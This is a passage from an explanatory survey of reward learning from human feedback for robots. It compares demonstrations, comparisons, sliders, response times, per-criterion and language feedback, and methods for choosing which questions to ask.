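After learning from demonstrations, the robot refines its belief by asking for comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this order yields the most information. The robot controls only the comparisons, not the demonstrations, and it can choose better comparisons once it has a rough idea of the reward. In simulations and in user studies with a seven-jointed Fetch arm, DemPref learned rewards more efficiently than methods that used only one kind of feedback.

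Comparisons can also correct errors that further demonstrations would repeat. A robot arm with many joints is hard to steer, so a person may be unable to demonstrate the motion they want. Some people also want a robot to behave differently from how they do. Bıyık and colleagues cite research in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drove themselves.

### When people make mistakes

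The case for starting with demonstrations assumes that people are reasonably good at giving them. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* tested this assumption with simulated people on a grid of coloured tiles. Even when these people were equally rational in every kind of feedback, demonstrations were the most informative kind only when their level of rationality, β, was high, and comparisons were more informative when it was low.

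A simplified version of the paper's example shows why. Suppose a person cares about only one of four aspects of how the robot opens a drawer, such as speed or noise, and wants either a lot of it or very little. That makes eight equally likely reward functions, or 3 bits of uncertainty. The person can demonstrate any of 100 motions. Eight are extreme in one aspect, such as a very fast or very slow pull, and the other 92 are moderate. The extreme motion the person wants has a reward of 1, its opposite has a reward of −1, and all other motions have a reward of 0.

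At β = 10, the person almost always demonstrates the motion they want, and the robot gains 2.98 bits, more than any yes-or-no answer could provide. At β = 1, the person picks that motion only 2.7% of the time, because there are 99 others to choose from, and the robot gains 0.02 bits. If the robot instead asks them to choose between a very fast pull and a very slow one, it gains 0.12 bits, about seven times as much, even though there is a three-in-four chance that they don't care about speed. The comparison does better because it removes 98 options that would have taught the robot little.

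A robot has to estimate β, and if the estimate is wrong, it may misinterpret the feedback it gets or ask for the wrong kind. In one simulation, comparisons had a β of 10 and demonstrations a β of 0.1, but the robot assumed 1 for both. Correcting β made a large difference to the robot's choice of question, because it had not known that comparisons were its most reliable source. In another, demonstrations were the most reliable kind with a β of 1, but the robot assumed 10 for everything. It mostly asked for demonstrations, which was reasonable, but trusted them far too much, so correcting β mattered more when interpreting feedback than when choosing what to ask for.

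The paper advises assuming a low β when in doubt. If a person makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under their true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, so a robot that assumes a high β may reject the true reward function. If the person makes no mistakes, the true reward function remains among the best-fitting ones at any β. But this reasoning covers only how the robot interprets feedback, not how it chooses what feedback to request. A robot that underestimates how well people answer comparisons may ask for too few of them.

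The researchers also ran a study with seven people, who each gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons on a grid. The screen showed how much each tile colour was worth, and participants used those values instead of their own preferences. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations difficult by having the marker move six times a second and keep sliding in its last direction unless the person pressed a key.

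For each participant, the researchers estimated β from four reward functions and then had the robot learn a fifth. Using the estimated β instead of assuming β = 1 improved learning from demonstrations but made no significant difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the robot could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. The statistical tests treated 35 trials from seven people as independent, so they probably overstate the certainty of these results. Estimating β this way may be harder outside a grid, because people must act on a reward function that someone else has given them.

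### Six kinds of feedback with neural networks

All these experiments involved rewards with only a few unknown weights. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) instead trained neural reward models on ten simulated tasks: six involved moving a body, such as by walking or swimming, three involved driving, and one was a Meta-World task for a robot arm.

Metz and colleagues simulated six kinds of feedback: comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, ratings from 1 to 10, "descriptions" that gave a score to a group of similar states and actions, and comparisons between two such groups. Each reward model learned from 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps, or from 10,000 groups. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trained a policy on the model's predicted rewards.

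With error-free feedback, no single kind was best on every task. Descriptions and comparisons of groups generally produced the best policies, but demonstrations worked best on the swimming task. At least one other kind of feedback equalled or beat ordinary comparisons across the tasks. On three tasks, some kinds of feedback produced policies as good as the expert policies that supplied the demonstrations. On other tasks, including swimming and a four-legged walker called Ant, training on the true reward worked much better than training on any learned reward.

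Metz and colleagues then added random errors to the rewards behind the feedback, so that close comparisons flipped more often than clear ones. Reward models trained on descriptions stayed closest to the true reward, while those trained on ratings and comparisons moved further from it. The effect on policies was less predictable. Moderate noise sometimes improved them, especially with corrections, perhaps because it stopped the reward model from relying on tiny differences between similar segments. On a simulated humanoid, reward models that correlated only weakly with the true reward still trained policies nearly as good as the experts.

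When Metz and colleagues reduced the number of labels, comparisons held up relatively well, while ratings and descriptions got noticeably worse. The test may have put ratings and descriptions at a disadvantage, because the researchers randomly sampled the existing labels without recomputing the rating scale or the groups for the smaller datasets.

These results do not rank the six kinds of feedback by how much information people could provide through each. Each description gave the robot the average true reward of a group as a number, which can hold much more information than a yes-or-no answer. Demonstrations were at a disadvantage because Metz and colleagues turned each one into a comparison between an expert segment and random behaviour. Each comparison produces one half-space, whereas Larian and colleagues counted one for every alternative the demonstrator rejected.

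The simulations also cannot show whether people could give this feedback. A description is a score for the average of many states and actions, which may be a pose the robot has never held and nobody could picture. The demonstrations came from trained policies, so nobody had to steer a humanoid through each step. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that their noise may underestimate human error, because it leaves out wrong button presses and misunderstood instructions. They also used the same number of labels for each kind of feedback, although 10,000 demonstrations would take a person far longer than 10,000 ratings.

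### Bits per minute

A robot that accounts for cost might prefer several quick answers to one slow demonstration. Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, in *INQUIRE*, built a program that makes this choice before every query. It can ask for a demonstration, a correction, a comparison or a yes-or-no verdict on a single trajectory. For each type *i*, it finds the question with the highest expected information gain and calculates

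$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\text{information gain}_i}{\log(\text{cost}_i)}$$

It then asks the question with the highest score. Fitzgerald and colleagues set the costs at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a verdict.

The four simulated problems used to test INQUIRE included landing a spacecraft and arranging toppings on a pizza. When all types of feedback were assumed to take the same effort, the program usually asked for one demonstration and then switched to comparisons, much as DemPref does. On the one problem that did not allow demonstrations, it asked for corrections for the first 14 to 18 queries and then for comparisons. With the unequal effort values, it asked for more yes-or-no verdicts, and on one problem it did so from the start.

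Over 20 queries, INQUIRE learned more accurate rewards on average than DemPref or any method limited to one type of feedback. It also had the best average accuracy relative to the effort its queries required. Its lead was clearest when the robot had to ask every question from the same starting state. In that setting, a robot that can only ask for demonstrations soon stops learning, because a second demonstration from the same state is usually very similar to the first.

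Some of INQUIRE's lead over DemPref may have come from choosing better comparisons, because the version of DemPref in the test used an older rule for selecting them. The teacher was a program that judged trajectories by the true reward, so the results do not show how well INQUIRE learns from tired or confused people.

The scoring rule also weakens the effect of cost. A demonstration has four times the cost of a verdict, but because the program divides by the logarithm of the cost, a demonstration needs only 1.9 times as much information to match a verdict's score. This ratio depends on the units of cost, so if every cost were ten times higher, it would fall to 1.35. Dividing by the cost itself would avoid this problem, and the score would be in bits per minute if cost were measured in minutes.

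Calculating bits per minute requires knowing how long each kind of feedback takes, and these studies report few measurements. The costs that Fitzgerald and colleagues used were only examples. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* chooses queries without accounting for time or mental effort, but its user study gives a rough idea of the time involved. Each demonstration lasted at most 25 steps at six steps a second, or about four seconds of steering. The researchers planned 45 minutes for all 50 answers, including instructions and practice. In such a simple grid, a demonstration may take no longer than the three to five seconds that Christiano's contractors needed for a comparison.

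A demonstration on a physical arm takes at least as long as the task itself, plus the time to put everything back. If this comes to two minutes, a person could answer about 30 comparisons in the same time, at four seconds each. If they are right 90% of the time, their answers carry at most 16 bits. If the questions are poorly chosen and each answer carries only a tenth of a bit, the total is 3 bits. The demonstration is the better use of time if it gives the robot more information about the reward than the comparisons would. A first demonstration might well do so, but a fifth from the same starting position probably would not.

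This calculation assumes that the robot already has recordings to show. If it must perform two new 20-second motions for every comparison, the person can answer only three comparisons in two minutes, which provide at most 1.6 bits in total.

At some point, no question is worth the person's time. Bıyık and colleagues therefore gave DemPref a stopping rule that makes the robot stop asking when the burden of the next question outweighs the information it is expected to provide.

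## Getting more from each comparison: sliders, rankings, response times and reasons

People spend much of each comparison watching the clips, so a robot can save their time by learning more from each viewing. For example, it can ask how much better one clip is, or record how quickly the person chose. Bıyık uses the term "comparative feedback" for two-way choices, choices among many clips, rankings and sliders.

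### What richer answers could carry

A question with *N* possible answers carries at most log₂ *N* bits.

| Question | Possible answers | Most bits | Most bits per clip watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two is better? | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Which of two, or "about equal"? | 3 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Which of four is best? | 4 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Rank four from best to worst | 24 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Slider with 21 positions between two | 21 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

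Ranking four clips gives the order of all six pairs among them, but it provides less than 6 bits because the pairs depend on one another. If *A* beats *B* and *B* beats *C*, then *A* must also beat *C*.

People's mistakes keep the real gains well below these limits. Suppose one of four clips is better than the other three, which are equally good, and the robot has no information about which one it is. If an infallible person picks the best of the four, the robot gains 2 bits. If the person compares only two of them, it gains 0.5 bits, because half the time neither is the best clip and the choice is random. If the best clip is instead worth 1 more than the others and the person chooses with β = 1, they pick it out of four only 48% of the time, and the robot gains 0.17 bits, against 0.08 from comparing two. Choosing from four also means watching twice as many clips, so at this level of noise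 it gives only slightly more information per clip.

For rankings, the usual assumption is the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best clip, then the best of those left, and so on. For three clips and β = 1,

$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)} + e^{R(C)}} \times \frac{e^{R(B)}}{e^{R(B)} + e^{R(C)}}$$

Rankings can also show which preferences belong to the same person, which anonymous comparisons from a mixed group cannot. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) uses the example of a robot that puts a banana on one of three shelves for users who disagree about where it belongs. If half the people in a household rank the shelves top, middle, bottom and the other half rank them bottom, middle, top, every comparison between two shelves splits evenly. The same happens in a household where half prefer middle,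 top, bottom and half prefer bottom, top, middle. A robot that sees only anonymous comparisons can't tell the two households apart, although nobody in the first wants the middle shelf most and half the people in the second do. Rankings would distinguish them. The robot could also link each person's preferences by recording who gave each comparison.

### Sliders

With a slider, the person still watches two clips but marks how strongly they prefer one. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, model the position ψ as running from −1, a strong preference for *B*, to 1, a strong preference for *A*:

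$$\psi = \frac{R(A) - R(B)}{\alpha\,\delta}, \quad \text{cut off at } -1 \text{ and } 1$$

Here δ is the largest difference in reward between any two trajectories the robot could show. The number α, between 0 and 1, describes how readily the person uses the ends of the slider. Someone with α = 0.5 pushes the slider all the way once the difference in reward reaches half of δ.

If the slider stops short of an end, the robot learns an exact relation between the weights. In the example of speed and roughness, choosing a clip that is 2 units faster and 1 unit rougher shows only that *c*, the penalty for each unit of roughness, is at most 2. If the person also puts the slider at 0.25, the robot learns that 2 − *c* equals 0.25 × αδ. αδ is also unknown, but a second answer can supply another equation. Suppose the next clip is 1 unit faster and 1 unit rougher than its rival, and the person leaves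 the slider in the middle. Then 1 − *c* = 0, so *c* is 1 and αδ is 4.

An error-free slider answer leaves a flat slice through the space of weights instead of the half-space left by a choice. If the slider reaches an end, the robot gets only an inequality, but it is tighter than the one from a choice because the difference must be at least αδ.

Wilde and colleagues use this to prove that, if a person makes no mistakes and answers the same queries both ways, the worst estimate still consistent with the slider answers is never further from the truth than the worst estimate consistent with the choices. Every set of weights that fits the slider answers also fits the choices, so the slider can only remove candidates. The proof does not show how much the slider helps, or what happens when people place it carelessly.

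To allow for carelessness, the model adds random noise to the slider position and rounds it to the nearest notch. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 in simulations, but Wilde and colleagues raised it to 0.35 for the studies with people after pilot trials. If every position is equally likely in advance, a 21-notch slider carries a little over 2 bits at the lower noise level and about 0.9 at the higher one. A two-way choice carries just under 0.9 bits and about 0.55 at the same levels. With realistic noise, the slider therefore gives about 1.7 times as much information as a two-way choice, rather than the 4.4 times that the limits suggest.

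The simulations compared sliders with "soft choice", in which people can also answer "about equal", on a driving task with ten features and 284 simulated people per method. After 20 randomly chosen queries, the alignment between the learned and true weights was 0.75 with sliders and 0.64 with soft choice, where 1 means that the weights point in the same direction. When a program chose queries for their information gain, alignment was 0.86 with sliders and 0.77 with soft choice. The effect on driving was smaller because the robot was already doing well. With informative queries, its best trajectory earned 97% of the possible reward with soft choice and 100% with sliders.

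In two studies, participants judged online videos of a Fetch robot arm serving drinks. They cared about five things, including which drink it brought and whether it carried the drink over a pan. Eighteen people answered randomly chosen queries in the first study, and 14 answered informative ones in the second, with ten queries for each method. In both studies, rewards learned from sliders predicted new answers significantly better than rewards learned from soft choice, but the new answers were themselves slider positions, which may have favoured the slider. Participants also rated the best trajectory according to each learned reward. Soft choice scored slightly higher in the first study and slightly lower in the second, but neither difference was significant, so the studies don't show that sliders improved the robot's behaviour.

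### Response times

A robot can also learn how strong a preference is without asking, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Psychologists explain this with the drift-diffusion model. While someone is deciding, evidence for each option builds up in their mind, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. If *u* is the difference in reward, the evidence after time τ is

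$$E(\tau) = u\,\tau + B(\tau)$$

where *B*(τ) is a random walk called Brownian motion. The person chooses *A* when the evidence reaches +*a* and *B* when it reaches −*a*. A large difference pushes the evidence steadily towards one threshold. When the difference is close to zero, the evidence wanders until chance carries it across. The model gives both the chance of each answer and the average time it takes:

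$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2au}} \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{a}{u}\tanh(au)$$

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2*a*. A cautious person, with a high threshold, is slower but more reliable. With *a* = 1, the formulas give these values:

| Difference in reward | Chance of choosing the better option | Mean decision time (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
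| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 6 | 99.9994% | 0.17 |

As with the stuck drawer, mistakes become too rare to reveal how strong a preference is. To tell a difference of 3 from one of 6 from mistakes alone, the robot would have to notice that the person errs once in 400 answers instead of once in 160,000. But the person takes twice as long on average to decide when the difference is 3, which the robot could detect after about a dozen answers.

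Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, turn this into a simple method. If a choice of *A* counts as +1 and a choice of *B* as −1, the two formulas imply that

$$\frac{u}{a} = \frac{\text{mean choice}}{\text{mean decision time}}$$

The program calculates this ratio for each pair it has asked about and fits the reward weights by ordinary linear regression. In theory and in simulations, response times helped most when preferences were strong and added little when they were weak. People also express strong preferences faster. By contrast, a robot that learns only from choices does better with close comparisons, which people answer slowly.

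Li and colleagues tested the method on three existing datasets of human choices and response times. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant's data, then used it to simulate that person's answers to new questions. Within the same total time, a program that used both choices and response times misidentified the simulated person's favourite option less often than one that used choices alone. But the simulated people followed exactly the model that the method assumes, and none of the tests involved a robot.

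The ratio works best when people answer the same question several times, which is rare when a robot keeps producing new clips. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, instead train a neural network on questions that each have a single answer. This requires a prediction *t* of how long people take on each pair, and an error in that prediction would normally distort the learned reward. If *t* were 10% too high, the reward difference would come out about 10% too low. Their loss function corrects for this:

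$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Y - (T - t)\,\tilde{u} - u\,t\big)^2\Big]$$

*Y* is the choice, *T* is the time the person took, and *ũ* is a rough first estimate of the reward difference, for example from choices alone. When *ũ* is close to *u*, the two terms containing *t* almost cancel, so small errors in the predicted time have little effect. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error with their method grows only polynomially. They confirmed the advantage on synthetic data and a set of AI-generated images, but they simulated both the choices and the response times and did not test the method on robots.

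Real response times also depend on who is answering and what else they are doing. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only the order of the times, and only within groups of similar answers, such as those from one person. Suppose somebody takes 1.2 seconds to prefer an open drawer to a shut one, and 2.3 seconds to prefer a smooth pull to a jerky one. The program ranks the first preference as stronger than the second and fits a Plackett–Luce model to the ranking, using the difference in reward between the two clips in each comparison as its score. It also adds an imaginary comparison with a score of 0 at the bottom of the ranking, which pushes every preferred clip's reward above that of the clip it beat. A group with only one comparison gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, so the method can use answers with no recorded time.

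On synthetic data, ResponseRank matched the accuracy of a standard reward model with 61% to 83% as many comparisons. But real response times did not help on MultiPref, a dataset of judgements about chatbot answers from 227 crowdworkers. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the workers' other tasks, such as writing justifications, obscured how long each choice took. Agreement between annotators was a better guide to how strong a preference was. Ranking comparisons by how many of four people agreed raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points, but it requires four answers to each question.

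The researchers also tried ResponseRank on three simulated bodies and a driving task, with 5,000 queries each. They ranked the comparisons by the true difference in reward instead of response times. The policies were generally better, but the differences were often within the margin of error. None of these three projects shows that real response times help a robot learn. Video clips may make the times harder to interpret, since a person might decide as soon as the arm hits the cabinet or wait for both clips to end.

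Researchers have stayed interested in the method because recording response times takes almost no effort. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a certain kind of reward model cannot adapt to every new person from binary answers alone, but can if it also gets response times. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows how to estimate the average preference of a mixed, anonymous group from choices and response times. It notes that the standard datasets for training language models do not yet record response times.

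### One answer for each criterion

Sliders and response times show how strong a preference is, but not the reason for it. In the toast task from *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, a person had to weigh an unhygienic attempt against one that dropped the toast. Torne and colleagues avoid this problem by asking for a separate binary answer on each criterion, such as hygiene, speed or damage to the toast. The annotator watches two complete attempts side by side and picks the better one on each criterion or calls them equal. Five criteria could supply up to 5 bits from one viewing, but the total is lower if the answers are correlated, for example if the faster attempt is usually also the smoother one.

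The reward model is a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text. It takes the video and the name of a criterion and outputs a score for that criterion. Torne and colleagues train it by applying the Bradley–Terry loss to each criterion separately. Because the criterion is given in words, the model can treat "speed" and "fast" as related.

They train the policy to imitate all the recorded attempts, good and bad, and include each attempt's scores in the instructions the policy receives, rather than adding the scores into a single reward. The policy learns what a fast or an unhygienic attempt looks like. When the robot is put to work, the instructions specify high scores, and a user can change the robot's behaviour by specifying different ones.

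A Franka arm learned four tasks this way: placing a cube in a chosen bowl, folding shorts, moving toast to a plate and setting a table. Each result comes from 20 attempts per method.

| Method | Table | Toast | Shorts | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate criteria | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |
| Imitating demonstrations and successful attempts | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| One overall preference, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
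| One overall preference, roughly as many answers | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |

The average was 38 percentage points higher than the next best method's, which used success labels to select attempts worth imitating. The lead over using a single overall preference was slightly larger. Collecting more overall preferences barely helped, even though the toast task then had 1,492 pairs instead of 295. The cube task exaggerates the advantage somewhat, because Torne and colleagues designed it to test whether a user could redirect the robot to a different bowl. Without that task, the lead over the imitation method is 33 points.

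Results in simulation were less one-sided. On a task of putting two objects into boxes in the right order, separate criteria led to 84% success and overall preferences to 79%, a difference within the margin of error. Methods based on success labels reached at most 17%, probably because the initial data contained few complete successes. Another method averaged the same separate scores and trained the policy by giving more weight to high-scoring attempts, but it reached only 18%. Much of the benefit therefore depends on how the policy uses the answers.

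In a second simulated task, the robot had to put a nut on the right-hand peg. It had seen fast and slow demonstrations for the left-hand peg but only slow ones for the right. The policy trained on separate criteria combined speed with the correct peg and took about 253 steps, compared with 392 for the policy trained on a similar number of overall preferences.

Annotators gave each answer about 1.85 times faster than when they gave one overall preference per pair, because they watched the videos only once for several answers. A pair with five answers still took roughly 2.7 times as long as a pair with one overall preference. The tests also involved less freedom than the method's name suggests, since the researchers fixed the criteria in advance for every real task except the toast.

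### Reasons in plain language

A person can also tell the robot directly what to change. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), people watch one clip and type a request such as "move slower" or "move farther from the stove". If people can ask for more or less of each of three features, there are six possible requests, and one request can carry up to 2.6 bits.

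The robot first has to learn what the words mean. Hirota and colleagues collect pairs of trajectories, *A* and *B*, each pair with a sentence describing how *B* differs from *A*. They train one neural network to turn each trajectory into a list of numbers, φ, and another to turn the sentence into a list of the same length, ψ. Training adjusts both networks so that φ(*B*) − φ(*A*) points in the same direction as ψ. Adding the numbers for "move slower" to those for a trajectory gives the numbers for an imaginary, slower version of it.

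The robot treats the request as a comparison in which the person preferred the imaginary clip to the real one. It also assumes that the person asked for the change they wanted most, and so preferred this imaginary clip to those that other requests would have produced. One sentence from the person therefore gives the robot several comparisons. In simulation, rewards learned from both kinds of comparison were more accurate than those learned from either alone.

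Ten people tested the method on a real robot arm that had to take a spoon from a hook without hitting a pan. Each gave 20 language requests and 20 ordinary comparisons. In a survey, they scored the language method 23.9% higher on average, and they rated the trajectories it selected during training significantly higher. Each language request took 11.3% less time on average than a comparison, even with typing, because people watched one clip instead of two.

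These figures leave out the work of teaching the robot the vocabulary. For this one kitchen, Hirota and colleagues collected 321 trajectories and used a language model to help build a set of nearly 500 sentences. The robot understands only requests about objects from that training, and each request should concern one feature. It would struggle with "be careful around that stove", which could mean slow down or keep away.

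### Consistency and effort

One objection to all these methods is that people with the same preferences may express them differently. Suppose two people have the same reward function, and the difference between two clips is 30% of the maximum. A person with α = 1 puts the slider at 0.3, and a person with α = 0.5 puts it at 0.6. A robot that assumed α = 1 for both would treat the second person's preference as twice as strong as the first's. Wilde and colleagues avoid this by estimating α for each person, but the robot must then learn an extra number from the same answers. They also acknowledge that the high noise in their user studies may mean people do not use sliders as the model assumes.

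Asking people to say how strongly they prefer an option may not solve the problem. MultiPref's annotators marked each preference as slight or clear, but this extra information improved ResponseRank by only 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. A robot can ignore the slider's exact position and use only the side the person chose, but only if it can detect that the position is unreliable.

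Richer answers also take more effort. In both drink-serving studies, participants found soft choice slightly easier than the slider, and they did not find the slider more expressive. In the spoon study, nine of the ten people considered language time-efficient and only one said so of comparisons, but eight called comparisons convenient and six said the same of language. A designer who considers only time may therefore choose a method that people find less convenient.

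This objection mostly doesn't apply to separate criteria, because each answer is still a choice between two clips. People vary in the criteria they name, and annotators of the toast task used 41 labels, but this does little harm if the reward model treats labels with the same meaning alike. Conflicts between criteria are harder to handle. An annotator can say that one attempt was faster and the other more careful without saying how much speed they would give up for care. In Torne and colleagues' method, somebody still has to decide that tradeoff by choosing which scores to ask the robot for.

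## Choosing which question to ask

Robots often learn little from randomly chosen questions, even when people give detailed answers. *Active learning* methods instead choose each question by estimating how much the robot will learn from the answer.

### The query loop

Most of these methods repeat four steps:

1. The robot holds a belief about the reward function, which assigns a probability *P*(*w*) to every possible set of weights *w*. A program represents the belief by drawing a sample of weights from it, in which likelier weights appear more often.
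2. The program scores each candidate pair of clips by how useful the answer would be.
3. The person compares the two clips in the pair with the highest score.
4. The program updates the belief, draws a new sample and returns to step 2.

If the person gives answer *q* to query *Q*, the update follows Bayes' rule:

$$P(w \mid Q, q) \propto P(q \mid Q, w)\, P(w)$$

Weights that made the answer likely gain probability, and weights that made it unlikely lose it.

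The loop chooses each question without planning later ones, because finding the best sequence would take far too much computation. *Asking Easy Questions*, by Bıyık and colleagues, proves that when the score is information gain, a sequence chosen this way yields at least 95% as much information as the best possible sequence one-third as long. The proof assumes a finite set of candidate questions and ignores sampling errors.

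### Volume removal and information gain

An older way to score questions is *volume removal*. When a person never makes mistakes, the best question cuts the feasible set in half. Volume removal extends this idea to people who do make mistakes. In step 4, the program multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer. The total probability falls below 1 until the program rescales it, and volume removal picks the pair with the largest expected fall:

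$$\text{volume removed} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\,1 - P(q \mid Q, w)\,\big]$$

For two clips, the score is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the robot's estimate of the chance that the person will pick the first clip. The score is highest, at 0.5, when the robot's estimate gives both answers equal chances.

But both answers are also equally likely when the two clips are identical. The person then chooses at random whatever their weights are, so step 4 halves the probability of every set of weights. This removes half the total probability, which gives the question a perfect score, but rescaling then restores exactly the belief the robot started with. Bıyık and colleagues prove that no question scores higher than a pair of identical clips under this rule. They explain that volume removal worked in practice only because the search for the best pair usually got stuck on some other pair.

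Information gain avoids this problem by subtracting the person's own uncertainty from the robot's uncertainty about the answer, as in the formula derived earlier. With a sample of *M* sets of weights, the program can estimate it as

$$I \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{q}\sum_{w} P(q \mid Q, w)\,\log_2 \frac{M\,P(q \mid Q, w)}{\sum_{w'} P(q \mid Q, w')}$$

The calculation takes about as long as volume removal. Suppose the robot is choosing between two equally likely reward functions, *R*₁ and *R*₂:

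| Pair of clips | Chance of picking the first clip under *R*₁ | Under *R*₂ | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Clearly different | 90% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.53 bits |
| First clip usually better | 99% | 60% | 0.33 | 0.21 bits |

Volume removal gives the pair of identical clips the same score as the pair of clearly different ones. It ranks both above the third pair, even though the third pair would teach the robot something.

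The robot that reaches for plates faces the same problem when it asks about speeds of 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. It could instead ask about 2 and 8. Both questions split the range of possible speeds at 5, so volume removal scores them equally. Suppose each metre per second away from the person's preferred speed costs 1 unit of reward, and β = 1. The robot then gains about 0.007 bits from asking about 4.9 and 5.1, and about 0.76 bits from asking about 2 and 8. The second question is roughly a hundred times as informative because most people would clearly prefer one of its two speeds.

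Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four simulated tasks, including driving near another car and tossing an object into a basket. For each task they drew 100 reward functions at random and simulated a person's answers, including mistakes. The robot learned the weights faster with information gain than with volume removal on all four tasks, whether or not the person could answer "about equal". Information gain also led to fewer wrong answers than volume removal, especially early on, but only slightly fewer than random questions.

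They then tested the rules with 15 people on the driving and tossing simulations and 12 people on a real Fetch robot. For each task, participants answered 15 questions from each rule in a random order, without knowing which rule had produced each question. Participants rated the information gain questions significantly easier on all three tasks. On driving and tossing, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. The study did not include random questions, so it doesn't show how much people gain from active learning.

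### When to stop

The same researchers give each question a cost *c*(*Q*), measured in bits, and subtract it from the information gain:

$$r = \max_Q \big[\, I(Q) - c(Q) \,\big]$$

The robot should stop asking when *r* is negative. Suppose the penalty for asking a question is equivalent to 0.1 bits and the best one available would provide 0.08. Asking a series of questions would not help, because earlier answers can only reduce, on average, how much later ones add. Bıyık and colleagues use this property to prove that this stopping rule is optimal.

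The difficulty is deciding how many bits a person's time is worth. In one set of simulations, the researchers based the cost on when learning had levelled off for 100 simulated people, then tested the stopping rule on 100 others. The rule ended the questions close to the point where total information gain minus total cost was highest. The cost was also lower for pairs of clips that differed mainly in one feature, which the researchers assumed people would find easier to interpret.

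### Information that changes what the robot does

A robot that maximises information gain tries to learn the whole reward function, but it may only need to know which behaviour is best. Suppose an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps a person walk, has four gaits. The robot is 90% sure that the wearer prefers gait *A* to gait *D*. It is certain that both are better than *B* and *C*, but has no idea which of those two is worse. If the wearer makes no mistakes, comparing *B* with *C* yields 1 bit of information and comparing *A* with *D* yields 0.47 bits. The robot would therefore ask about *B* and *C*, even though the answer cannot change which gait it should use.

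*Regret* measures how much reward the robot loses by not choosing the best behaviour. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the wearer prefers *D*, in which case *D* would be 5 units better than *A*. A robot that uses *A* without asking then has an expected regret of 0.5 units. Comparing *A* with *D* would remove this regret, while comparing *B* with *C* would leave it unchanged. Regret-based selection therefore favours comparing *A* with *D*, even though that question is less informative.

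*POLAR* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2022) is a toolbox for tuning robots from human feedback that supports both aims. To reduce regret, it uses *Thompson sampling*, which draws a few reward functions at random from the belief, finds the best action under each, and shows the person those actions. *A* and *D* would appear in proportion to how likely the robot thinks each is to be best, and *B* and *C* would never appear.

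To learn more of the reward function, POLAR chooses questions by information gain, but only within a "region of interest". An exoskeleton's wearer has to walk in every gait they judge, so POLAR excludes gaits that are probably unpleasant. It keeps a gait only if the gait's estimated reward, plus an allowance for uncertainty, is above a chosen threshold. The wearer also compares each new gait with a few recent ones they can still remember, so one walk provides several answers.

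Tucker and colleagues compared the approaches in a simulation with a known reward function. Thompson sampling mostly tried actions with high rewards, while information gain spread its choices more evenly but still avoided poor actions. The comparison did not measure how many answers each approach saves. Earlier experiments with the Atalante exoskeleton had used regret minimisation to find a comfortable gait for each wearer, and information gain to study what makes gaits comfortable. That knowledge could also help if conditions change and the best gait is no longer available.

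### Choosing questions for neural reward models

With ten weights, a program can sample from the robot's belief directly. A neural network has thousands of weights or more, so researchers usually approximate the belief with an *ensemble*, which is several networks trained on the same answers from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree about familiar clips and disagree about unfamiliar ones. If a fraction *p* of them predict that the person will prefer *A*, the ensemble's disagreement is

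$$p\,(1-p)$$

Christiano and colleagues used this score to choose questions for their simulated robots and Atari games. It is quick to compute but doesn't account for how confident each network is. Suppose four networks predict that the person will prefer *A* with probabilities of 51%, 51%, 49% and 49%. Disagreement is at its maximum of 0.25, but the information gain is only 0.0003 bits because every network predicts an almost random choice. If the predictions are instead 95%, 95%, 95% and 5%, disagreement falls to 0.19 and information gain rises to 0.56 bits.

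Retraining an ensemble after every answer is slow, so programs often ask questions in batches. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, asked ten questions per round when teaching a simulated two-legged body called HalfCheetah to run. But the ten highest-scoring questions may be nearly identical. In the earlier example of a drawer that a person wants opened quickly or gently, an answer that is right 90% of the time gives the robot 0.53 bits. Asking the same question again adds at most 0.21 bits, even if the person's mistakes are independent. A good batch must therefore balance high scores against variety.

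Another approach is to build a better belief. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, introduce a method called PreferenceEKF. Instead of tracking uncertainty about every weight θ in the network, it tracks a list *z* of 200 numbers that control all the weights together:

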